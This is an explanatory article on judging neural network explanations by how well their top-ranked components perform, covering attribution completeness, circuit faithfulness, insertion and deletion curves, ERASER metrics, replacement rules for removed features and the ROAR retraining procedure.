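# Judging neural network explanations by how well their first components perform

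## Ordered explanations, their first components and the meanings of completeness

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. This arithmetic uses millions or billions of values learned from data, and nobody can read the reason for a particular answer directly from them. Interpretability researchers try to find that reason, often by ranking pixels, words or internal parts of the network from most to least important.

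Few people use every entry in such a ranking. A doctor may look only at the brightest patches of a heat map over a scan, and an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may edit only the twenty highest-ranked parts. If a reader or a tool uses only the first k entries, the quality of those entries alone matters more than the quality of the whole list.

### Input attributions, circuits and feature lists

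Input attributions rank parts of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the natural baseline is an all-black image. An attribution for the label "fireboat" gives every pixel of a photograph a number, and sorting the pixels by these numbers produces the ranking.

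A circuit is a subset of a model's internal parts, or of the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The task was to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, a type of internal part described below. The heads in their circuit were not ranked. Many newer methods rank the parts first and then select the circuit from the top of the ranking. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, take the top ten heads as the circuit of size ten and the top twenty as the circuit of size twenty, so one ranking gives circuits of many sizes.

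Feature lists rank units that a second network has learned. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a network, trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to plural nouns and another to the names of cities. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features of the language model Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated contribution to verb agreement, such as the choice of "are" over "is" after "The parents". They then kept different numbers of the highest-scoring features.

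A component is one unit that an explanation can include, whether a pixel, an attention head, a connection between model parts or a learned feature. An ordering ranks the components from most to least important. A prefix is the first k components of an ordering, used as an explanation by themselves. Prefixes of one ordering are nested, since the top three components include the top two. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this nesting to define the attribution task, under which scores should give the order in which to add components so that the model's error stays as low as possible. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that truncates a model's written reasoning, but a good early answer there suggests that the model did not need the later text.

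### Running a model on a few of its components

GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B are transformers, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block called an MLP then processes each token separately. A part's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable.

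Researchers often measure performance by the logit difference, which in the example above is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

As Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, the parts inside a circuit still need inputs from the parts outside it, so the circuit cannot run until something replaces those inputs. The replacement rule specifies what to use. Common rules replace the activation of each outside part with zero, its average over many model inputs, or its value on a different one.

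Taking the stand-in from another input is a form of activation patching, which means overwriting activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites selected activations, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved values. If the logit of "Paris" rises and the logit of "Rome" falls, that MLP carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are short English statements about where a building stands, so parts that deal only with language or sentence type should behave similarly in both runs, and patching them should change little.

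To test a prefix, the experimenter patches every component outside it at once. Components in the prefix compute as usual from whatever inputs reach them, while the others take their replacement values. For input attributions, the experimenter sets pixels outside the prefix to black or another baseline value. If the model still gives its original answer, the prefix is sufficient under that replacement rule. Patching the prefix and leaving the rest intact is a separate experiment, which tests whether those components are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

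### Scoring a prefix

Raw logit differences are hard to compare between tasks and models, and much recent work rescales them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a set of components C as

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

Here m is the performance measure, usually the logit difference. Its value is m(full) for the intact model, m(empty) when every component is replaced, and m(C) when only the components in C run normally. A score of 0 means that the model performs the same with only C running normally as with every component replaced, and a score of 1 means that it matches the intact model on this measure.

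Some invented numbers show the formula at work. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4 on the sentence about Mary and John. Replacing every component with its activation from a sentence in which the two names swap roles brings the value to −2, so the emptied model leans towards "John". A prefix of five heads reaches 2.5. Then

f = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

Dividing 2.5 by 4 would give about 0.63 but would ignore how far below zero the prefix started. The formula can also give values below 0 or above 1. A prefix that reached 5.2 would score 1.2, and one that fell to −3 would score below 0, so reading f as a percentage is a little misleading.

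Published figures do not all follow this definition. Wang and colleagues' circuit falls short of the full model by 0.46 out of 3.56, which they report as 87% of the model's performance. This calculation omits m(empty), so the result equals f only if the emptied model has a logit difference of zero. Shi and colleagues instead measure a distance between circuit and model, so a lower faithfulness score is better in their work.

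In the neuron study, Arora and colleagues divide the prefix's average gain by the average gap between the full and the emptied model, whereas the formula in *Matryoshka attribution* computes this ratio for each prompt and then averages the ratios. Suppose the gap is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the prefix gains 4.5 on the first and 1 on the second. The two ratios are 0.75 and 2, with an average of about 1.38, but dividing the total gain of 5.5 by the total gap of 6.5 gives about 0.85. A few prompts with small gaps can thus dominate an average of ratios.

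Repeating the measurement for many values of k gives a performance curve. Examples include insertion and deletion curves for input features, and the faithfulness curves used to compute the circuit scores CPR and CMD.

### What "complete" can mean

The literature uses "complete" in two largely unrelated technical senses. Whether a complete explanation must also be a good one to read from its first component onward depends on which sense applies.

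For attributions, Sundararajan and colleagues define completeness as the requirement that the scores of all features add up to the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. If a model sets an insurance premium 400 euros above the baseline premium, the scores of the applicant's features must total 400. They call this a sanity check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and consider it most clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, not just to pick the top label. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that other authors call this property local accuracy or efficiency.

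Scores can have the correct sum and still rank the features differently. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, a standard method gives each feature ½. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the same method gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. Both pairs sum to 1, as they should, because the output rises from 0 to 1 in either case. But the first pair ties the two features, while the second ranks x₂ above x₁.

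For circuits, completeness is a property of a set: nothing relevant to the task lies outside it. Wang and colleagues explain the need for this with a model that contains two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which can do the task alone. An explanation that names only one of them is perfectly faithful and still leaves out half of the machinery. Their test therefore knocks out the same parts in the circuit and in the full model. For every subset K of the circuit C, the performance of C without K should be close to the performance of the full model M without K:

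|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small,

where F is the average logit difference. In the example, let K be the whole of the named circuit. The explanation then has nothing left and fails the task, while the model carries on with its other circuit, and the large difference exposes the omission.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody checks them all. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes completeness as including all the important paths, and adopts a simpler test that removes the entire circuit once and measures what the rest of the model can still do. The neuron study by Arora and colleagues puts this on the same scale as faithfulness, replacing C with the circuit's complement. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so lower completeness scores are better. In the invented example, if the model without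 the circuit's five heads still has a logit difference of 1, the completeness score is (1 + 2) / 6 = 0.5, meaning that half of the behaviour remains without the circuit. The same paper also uses "completeness" for the summing property, in this case the conservation of attribution scores from layer to layer.

In ordinary speech, a complete explanation accounts for everything, and neither technical property guarantees that. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs of GPT-2 small intact when they traced and tested their circuit, so even a perfect result on their test would have covered only the attention heads. Yet in a preliminary experiment, the model could no longer perform the task once the researchers had knocked out all MLPs after the first layer. The choice of prompts narrows the account further. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between a prompt that asks which country Angela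 Merkel leads and one that asks the same about Joe Biden. This finds the components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

### Two orderings of the same three components

Suppose a model has only three components, A, B and C, with a logit difference of 4 when intact and −2 when emptied. Restoring A adds 4.2, restoring B adds 1.2 and restoring C adds 0.6, whatever else is present. One attribution method uses these amounts as the components' scores. Another scores A at 1, B at 2 and C at 3. Both sets of scores add up to 6, the change in logit difference to be explained, so both methods satisfy completeness in the summing sense even though they rank the components in opposite orders.

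| k | Kept under A, B, C | Logit difference | f | Kept under C, B, A | Logit difference | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −2.0 | 0 | none | −2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | 2.2 | 0.7 | C | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | A, B | 3.4 | 0.9 | C, B | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | A, B, C | 4.0 | 1 | C, B, A | 4.0 | 1 |

The first component alone recovers 70% of the behaviour in one list and 10% in the other. With the poorer list, the model still scores the wrong name higher after two of the three components are restored. Completeness of the full list cannot distinguish the two orderings. At k = 3 the lists contain the same components, so f must be 1 for both, and the circuit test gives both the same result because nothing remains outside the full set.

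An ordering also does not need scores with the right total. Adding 10 to every score would make the total wrong but leave the ranking, and hence every prefix, unchanged. Arora and colleagues similarly point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that only the order of the scores their method learns matters, so the attribution axioms do not constrain those scores.

In the table, the method that ranks C first is wrong about the components. But in real models, the value of one component often depends on which others are present, and then even a well-founded score can be a poor guide to what a component does alone. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from baseline to input, and credits the whole change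 of 1 to x₁. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to actual value, gives each feature ½. Both attributions are complete. However, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ stays at 0, the output is 0, so x₁ alone reproduces none of the behaviour, even though integrated gradients gives it all the credit.

The problem extends to the other axioms that usually accompany completeness. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the classical Shapley axioms, including completeness, do not guarantee that the resulting scores are suitable for choosing a subset of features.

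## Insertion and deletion curves for input features

Insertion and deletion curves test a ranking of input features. The experimenter adds or removes the top-ranked features of one input, a few at a time, and records the model's output after each step.

The usual procedure for images comes from *RISE* by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018). A deletion curve takes five steps:

1. Sort the pixels from most to least important for the predicted class.
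2. Run the classifier on the intact photograph and record the probability of that class.
3. Set the next batch of most important pixels to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is black.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

An insertion curve starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the original pixels in batches, again with the most important first. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion. A small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve therefore both indicate a good ranking.

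### Both areas for a five-word review

In an invented example, a model gives the film review "Superb, wonderful, funny, clever, short" a positive-sentiment score of 1. With every word missing, the score is 0. Either "superb" or "wonderful" adds 0.6, but having both adds no more than having one. "Funny" adds 0.2, and "clever" and "short" add 0.1 each. The ranking being tested is the order of the words in the review.

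| k | Score with only the top k words | Score without the top k words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

For d features with outputs y₀ to y_d, and straight lines between the points, the area under a curve is

area = (½y₀ + y₁ + … + y_(d−1) + ½y_d) / d.

The insertion area is (0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.68. The deletion area is (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) / 5 = 0.44.

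The insertion curve plots the score when only the first k features in the ranking are kept, which tests whether they are sufficient. The deletion curve plots the score when those features are removed, which tests whether they are necessary. "Superb" does well on the first test because it produces 60% of the score alone, but it fails the second because the score stays at 1 without it as long as "wonderful" is present.

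Different rankings of the same words can score best on the two tests, and no ranking of these five words is best on both. Moving "wonderful" to the end raises the insertion area from 0.68 to 0.76, because a word that adds nothing is no longer inserted early. The same move worsens the deletion area from 0.44 to 0.72, because one of the two strong words now stays in the text until the last step.

Some researchers trust the deletion curve more. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers it because deletion starts with the real photograph and tests the model on similar images, whereas insertion starts with an arbitrary black image. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) makes a similar argument and adds that the first few pixels largely determine both scores. The argument for deletion holds best for the early part of the curve, because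 a curve that runs to the end also includes almost black images, which are as far from the original as those at the start of insertion.

The choice of curve also affects which methods appear to perform best. According to *Making Sense of Dependence*, insertion favours spread-out importance maps, which bring in useful secondary information early, and deletion favours sharp ones. This is how it explains why RISE does best on insertion while the paper's own method does best on deletion.

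### From pixel flipping to ERASER

The idea is older than RISE. In 2015, Bach and colleagues tested heat maps on images whose pixels could take only two values, by switching the most relevant pixels to the opposite value. Researchers call this pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs by replacing squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. They called removal in order of importance "most relevant first", and summarised it with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

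AOPC = average over images of [1 / (L + 1)] × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top k regions)], for k from 0 to L.

Here f is the classifier's score for the predicted class and L is the number of regions removed. A larger AOPC means the score falls faster. In the film review, the drops are 0, 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so the AOPC is 3.3 / 6 = 0.55.

Samek and colleagues also removed regions in the opposite order, "least relevant first". If the ranking is good, the output should then stay almost unchanged for as long as possible. The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) is the average gap between the two curves, which is 1.2 / 6 = 0.2 for the review.

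Their main experiment used 5,040 images from each of three datasets and removed the first 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three. Maps based on the output's sensitivity to small pixel changes scored worse than a random order on one dataset. Several of the researchers had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, although they argue that the test does not favour it.

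Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a heat map that highlights the road is right about the classifier, but comparing the map with a box a person drew around the car would count the road as a mistake. On ImageNet photographs, with ResNet50 as the classifier, their method had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Grad-CAM, an established method that uses the network's internal gradients, had 0.123 and 0.677. Here too, the inventors' own method scored better on their new metric. Both comparisons are now old and are weak evidence of which attribution method is best today.

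For text, DeYoung and colleagues released *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language datasets in which people have marked the snippets that support each answer. It also includes two measures that need no human marking. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give them as

sufficiency = average over q of [p(x) − p(only the top q% of x)],

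comprehensiveness = average over q of [p(x) − p(x without its top q%)],

where p is the probability of the originally predicted class and q takes the values 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A low sufficiency score is good, since the top words then preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score is good. These are the insertion and deletion tests at five chosen lengths. At 20%, or one word of the film review, sufficiency is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and comprehensiveness is 1 − 1 = 0.

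Comprehensiveness resembles the circuit test of completeness that removes a whole circuit once, and is unrelated to scores that add up to a total. Papers also use the term differently. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) use "comprehensiveness" for a test that removes the least important pixels first, so a lower score is better.

### When one area determines the other

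Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area if both curves use the same replacement rule. Let s(T) be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's output on the full input and its output when only the features in T remain. Their two curves are

insertion(i) = s(top i features),

deletion(i) = 1 − s(top d − i features).

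Putting d − i in place of i in the second line gives deletion(d − i) = 1 − insertion(i). One curve is the other turned upside down and read from right to left, so the areas add up to 1. (The sums in the paper start at i = 1 and leave out one end point. This makes a difference of at most 1/d, which is negligible for a photograph with 50,000 pixels.)

The identity does not apply to the usual deletion curve. The paper describes removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but its formula keeps the top d − i features after i removals, so the least important features are removed first. In the film review, this order leaves scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. Subtracting each from 1 gives a curve with an area of 0.32, which equals 1 − 0.68, as the identity requires. The usual deletion area for the same ranking and model is 0.44.

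Least-important-first deletion always leaves a prefix of the ranking, so it repeats the insertion test in reverse. Most-important-first deletion leaves everything except a prefix, and the insertion curve contains no information about those inputs. The insertion curve and the most-important-first deletion curve are linked only in special cases. Suppose that "superb" adds 0.6 whatever else is present and "wonderful" adds nothing. The insertion curve does not change, but the area under the most-important-first deletion curve falls to 0.32. Every word has a fixed effect in this second model, so removing a prefix lowers the output by exactly what the prefix contributes alone. The extra 0.12 in the first model comes entirely from the two interchangeable words.

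Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, had already stated more plainly that an input with only its top k features restored is identical to one that has lost its d − k lowest-ranked features. They add that both curves must run to full length, but many do not. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels, to avoid images unlike anything in the training data, and *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. A shortened insertion curve covers only small prefixes, while a shortened least-important-first deletion curve covers only nearly complete images.

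The replacement rules often differ as well. Møller and colleagues follow RISE when they report results, using a blurred background for insertion and black pixels for deletion, and note that the identity holds only if both use the same rule. They use the identity to show that their training objective works for the area under either curve. The identity does not guarantee that the top-ranked features are necessary.

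### Comparing areas across inputs and models

The raw area under a curve depends on the model and the input as well as the ranking. If a model predicts a price of 100,000 euros for a house and 90,000 for a baseline house, and every feature raises the price, then every ranking gives an area between 90,000 and 100,000. Most of that area comes from the baseline price rather than the features.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its end points. For insertion they count the area above the line, and for deletion the area below it. In the first film-review model, the area under the line is 0.5, so the insertion score is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 and the deletion score is 0.5 − 0.44 = 0.06.

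Hama and colleagues show that a random order scores zero on average when every feature has a fixed effect, but interactions can change this. Over all 120 orderings of the five words, the average insertion area is 0.62, because one of the two interchangeable words usually appears early. A random order therefore scores 0.12 on average, and the tested ranking beats it by only 0.06. The average deletion area is also 0.62, so a random order scores −0.12 on average and the ranking beats it by 0.18. These two random-order scores add up to zero, as Hama and colleagues prove for interactions of any kind. Comparing the ranking with a random order is more informative here than comparing it with the line.

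The review also illustrates their finding that Shapley values need not give the best order. The Shapley value is 0.3 for each of the two strong words, 0.2 for "funny" and 0.1 for each of the others. Sorting by these values gives the tested ranking, which has an insertion area of 0.68, although 0.76 is possible. In logistic regression and other models that apply an increasing function to a sum of separate effects, sorting by Shapley value gives the best order.

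Published insertion and deletion scores vary with the model being explained. Petsiuk and colleagues say that their scores are better for ResNet50 than for the older classifier VGG16, and they attribute this to ResNet50 being more accurate. Their table shows better scores for ResNet50 only on insertion, where RISE scores 0.727 on ResNet50 and 0.666 on VGG16. On deletion, where lower is better, RISE scores 0.108 on ResNet50 and 0.098 on VGG16, and the other three methods they tested also score better on VGG16. A classifier that gave higher probabilities throughout would produce this pattern even if the rankings were equally good.

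The choice of dataset has a similar effect. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE has an insertion score of 0.978 on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), 0.61 on CIFAR (small photographs) and 0.50 on ImageNet (larger photographs). The survey attributes the decline to larger images, which need more pixels before accuracy rises. Deletion scores also fall on ImageNet, which would count as an improvement.

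In *Normalized AOPC* (2024), Edin and colleagues use toy models to show that a model's inner workings limit how low or high its AOPC can go. They then rescale each score between those limits. Deletion areas for the review show why this helps. In the first model, the 120 orderings give areas from 0.44 to 0.76, so 0.44 is the best possible area. In the second model, where "wonderful" adds nothing, the areas range from 0.24 to 0.76, so an area of 0.44 is only (0.76 − 0.44) / (0.76 − 0.24), or 62%, of the way from worst to best.

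*Normalized AOPC* acknowledges that the drawback is the amount of computation. Finding the exact limits may require running the model on every subset of features, which means 32 runs for five words and more than a million for twenty.

### Agreement between metrics and with known answers

Attribution methods often rank the same features differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. A reliable metric would help users choose between methods, so several groups have tested the metrics. The four studies below date from 2022 to 2024 and used image classifiers or small text classifiers. Their numbers may not apply to current language models.

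Gevaert and colleagues scored 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Correlations between different metrics were mostly low. Versions of the same deletion metric with different replacement rules correlated much more strongly, at 0.75 to 0.87 on ImageNet, but for insertion some correlations were as low as 0.54. The insertion metrics' rankings of the methods were also among the least consistent from image to image.

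In the same study, Gevaert and colleagues found that most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first versions of a metric carry largely the same information, and they suggested using only one of them to save computation. Wu and colleagues found an exception in 2024 when they tested ten explanation methods on three vision transformers. Integrated gradients was the best method on three metrics that remove the most important pixels first, and the worst on the one that removes the least important first. The two results are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues calculated correlations across images for each method and then averaged them, which does not show whether the two versions rank the methods in the same order.

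Wu and colleagues also found that the existing metrics often failed to separate real explanations from random ones. Random scores appeared to do about as well as several advanced methods and better than some. In one ImageNet example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 under all three rankings tested, one of which was random. After such a drop, the rest of the curve can hardly distinguish the rankings.

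They propose a different score, SaCo, which removes groups of pixels one at a time instead of cumulatively. For every pair of groups, it checks whether the group with the higher attribution also causes at least as large a drop in confidence. If so, the difference between the two attributions is added to a running total, and otherwise it is subtracted. Dividing this total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1, with random attributions scoring close to zero. SaCo's correlations with the four existing metrics were only 0.18 to 0.22, while those metrics had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another.

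SaCo also has a weakness when features can stand in for each other, so these low correlations do not establish that it is the better measure. In the film review, removing "superb" alone or "wonderful" alone does not change the score. If each word is a group and the attributions are the Shapley values, six pairs count against the explanation with a total weight of 1.0, and two count in its favour with a total of 0.2. SaCo is then −0.8 / 1.2 = −0.67. The cumulative deletion curve, however, shows that removing the top two words together lowers the score by 0.6.

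Chan and colleagues tested six text metrics by checking how often each rated an explanation from a real method above random scores for the same text. They built 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers (the language model BERT and a smaller convolutional network).

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
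| Comprehensiveness | Probability lost without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Probability lost with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation of importance with probability as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Importance correlation | Correlation of importance with probability as words are removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Fraction of words to flip | Share of top words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
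| Single-word flip | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric scores so low mainly because removing one word seldom changes the label, which leaves most pairs tied. Chan and colleagues recommend the two ERASER measures because they are accurate and need little computation, but these measures rated the random scores as good as or better than the real ones in roughly a quarter of the pairs. The test also assumes that a real method nearly always beats random scores, and it does not show whether a metric can tell which of two good explanations is better.

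A stronger test needs a model whose relevant features are known for certain. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built one by setting the weights of an image network by hand. The network counts pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour among them, so every pixel of those colours is equally relevant. The researchers ranked attribution methods by how well their maps matched these pixels, and compared this ranking with the one each metric produced.

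They ran the comparison on two versions of the network. One ignores colours it wasn't designed to handle, and the other reacts to them unpredictably, to imitate a trained network given an unfamiliar image.

| Metric | Correlation with the true ranking, unpredictable version | Correlation with the true ranking, well-behaved version |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
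| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output follows the sum of their attributions. In the unpredictable version, the insertion metric's ranking of the methods was almost unrelated to the true one. Unfamiliar inputs cannot fully explain this, because the correlation was still only 0.42 without them. The comparison itself may account for part of the remaining gap, because Zhang and colleagues' measure of a correct map depends on the size of each attribution, which insertion and deletion ignore, and because equally relevant pixels have no true order for a curve to measure.

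## What replaces the components that are left out

A test that keeps only the first few components of an ordering has to replace nearly all the others. The model then runs on an input, or on internal activations, unlike any that occurred in training. A low score for a short prefix may mean that the ordering is poor, or only that the replacement values disrupt the model.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. They took ResNet-50, which labels 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New copies of the network, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information to identify most of the photographs,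 but the original network could not use it. The same problem affects even a good ranking early on an insertion curve, when most pixels are still replaced. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also attributes the fall in pixel-flipping curves to both the lost information and the strangeness of isolated pixels.

Researchers call the replacement of a component ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways it can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals that never occurred together in training. Only the harm from deletion indicates how important the component was. The replacement rules below differ in how thoroughly they delete information and how much they spoof.

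### Rules for pixels and words

The simplest rule paints missing pixels black or in the dataset's average colour. Gevaert and colleagues point out that a pixel already close to the average barely changes, so its information can survive. A constant colour can also push the model towards a particular label. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that drifts towards "checkerboard" as more patches are blanked out.

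Random colours destroy the content of large regions better, but they add sharp local contrasts that photographs seldom contain. Blurring avoids those contrasts and tests whether the model needs the fine detail, but it deletes less because broad shapes and colours remain. Filling each segment of an image with its own mean colour has a similar weakness. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that this hid less from the classifier than using one colour for all segments, and that the difference grew when the segments were smaller.

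Imputation fills the gap with plausible content. The test then comes closer to asking what the model would answer if nobody knew what was in the missing region. Blücher and colleagues compared the average colour with four other fillers:

- a patch from a random training image
- a colour drawn from the same photograph
- a classical algorithm that continues the surrounding pixels into the gap
- a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content to fit the surroundings

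To compare the fillers, they removed random patches and recorded how much probability the classifier still gave to its original answer. The average over the whole curve is the score of a random ranking, which they call R-OMS. Diffusion gave the highest values. Patches from training images gave low values because, although they came from real photographs, their content contradicted the rest of the picture. The choice of filler caused more variation (0.188 on their measure of spread) than the number of patches (0.074), the model (0.055) or the shape of the patches (0.037).

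A high R-OMS is not enough to show that a rule is good, since a filler that left the photograph unchanged would score highest. Given a dog's ears and tail, a diffusion model may well draw the missing face, restoring what the experimenter meant to remove. Blücher and colleagues partly address this problem with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a list of patches and can skip some of them without any filler. Its outputs with skipped patches closely matched its outputs with diffusion-filled patches, which suggests that the filler did not restore much.

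### Forty set-ups and the rankings they gave

Blücher and colleagues then tested whether the rule affects which attribution method wins. They combined five fillers, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and ranked the same attribution methods in each on 100 ImageNet photographs. Deletion with the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings. Deletion with the least important first produced 23. Three of the methods show how far the order can change:

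| Removal order | Filler from training images | Filler from a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients | Layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients, integrated gradients |
| Least important first | Layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, plain gradients |

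Integrated gradients ranks first or last of the three methods depending on the filler, and changing the removal order reverses its rank again. Someone who wanted to promote one method could choose the set-up that favours it.

Part of the disagreement comes from how much room each test leaves for a good ranking to stand out. If R is the score of a random order, then

largest possible gain, most important first = R,

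largest possible gain, least important first = 1 − R.

Under a harsh rule, R is close to 0 and any removal ruins the prediction, so most-important-first deletion can hardly distinguish one ranking from another. Least-important-first deletion has the same difficulty under a gentle rule, where R is close to 1. This directly affects tests of prefixes, because least-important-first deletion is the insertion test run backwards. A test of what the top-ranked patches can do alone has the most room to distinguish rankings under harsh rules, but those rules also make the model's outputs least trustworthy. Blücher and colleagues found the most consistent least-important-first rankings at middling values of R.

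They fix this by subtracting one area from the other, which removes R from the score. This is essentially the ABPC of Samek and colleagues. The 40 set-ups then gave only seven different rankings of the methods, which differed mainly among neighbouring and low-ranked ones. The combined score is more consistent but has a drawback for anyone interested in short explanations, because it mixes what a prefix can do alone with what the model loses without it. A good result on one can offset a bad result on the other.

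A method can also score higher by using the same filler as the test. Shapley values, for instance, need a filler for absent features. In a test that filled gaps with the classical algorithm, Shapley values scored 0.47 when computed with the same filler and 0.40 when computed with the average colour. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, so Shapley values won with either filler.

### Retraining after removal

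Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem of unfamiliar images by making the images familiar. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each modified dataset, five times over to average out chance differences.
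4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

Removing the components that a good ranking puts first should lower accuracy more than removing components at random. On three image datasets, integrated gradients, plain gradients and a third basic method did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

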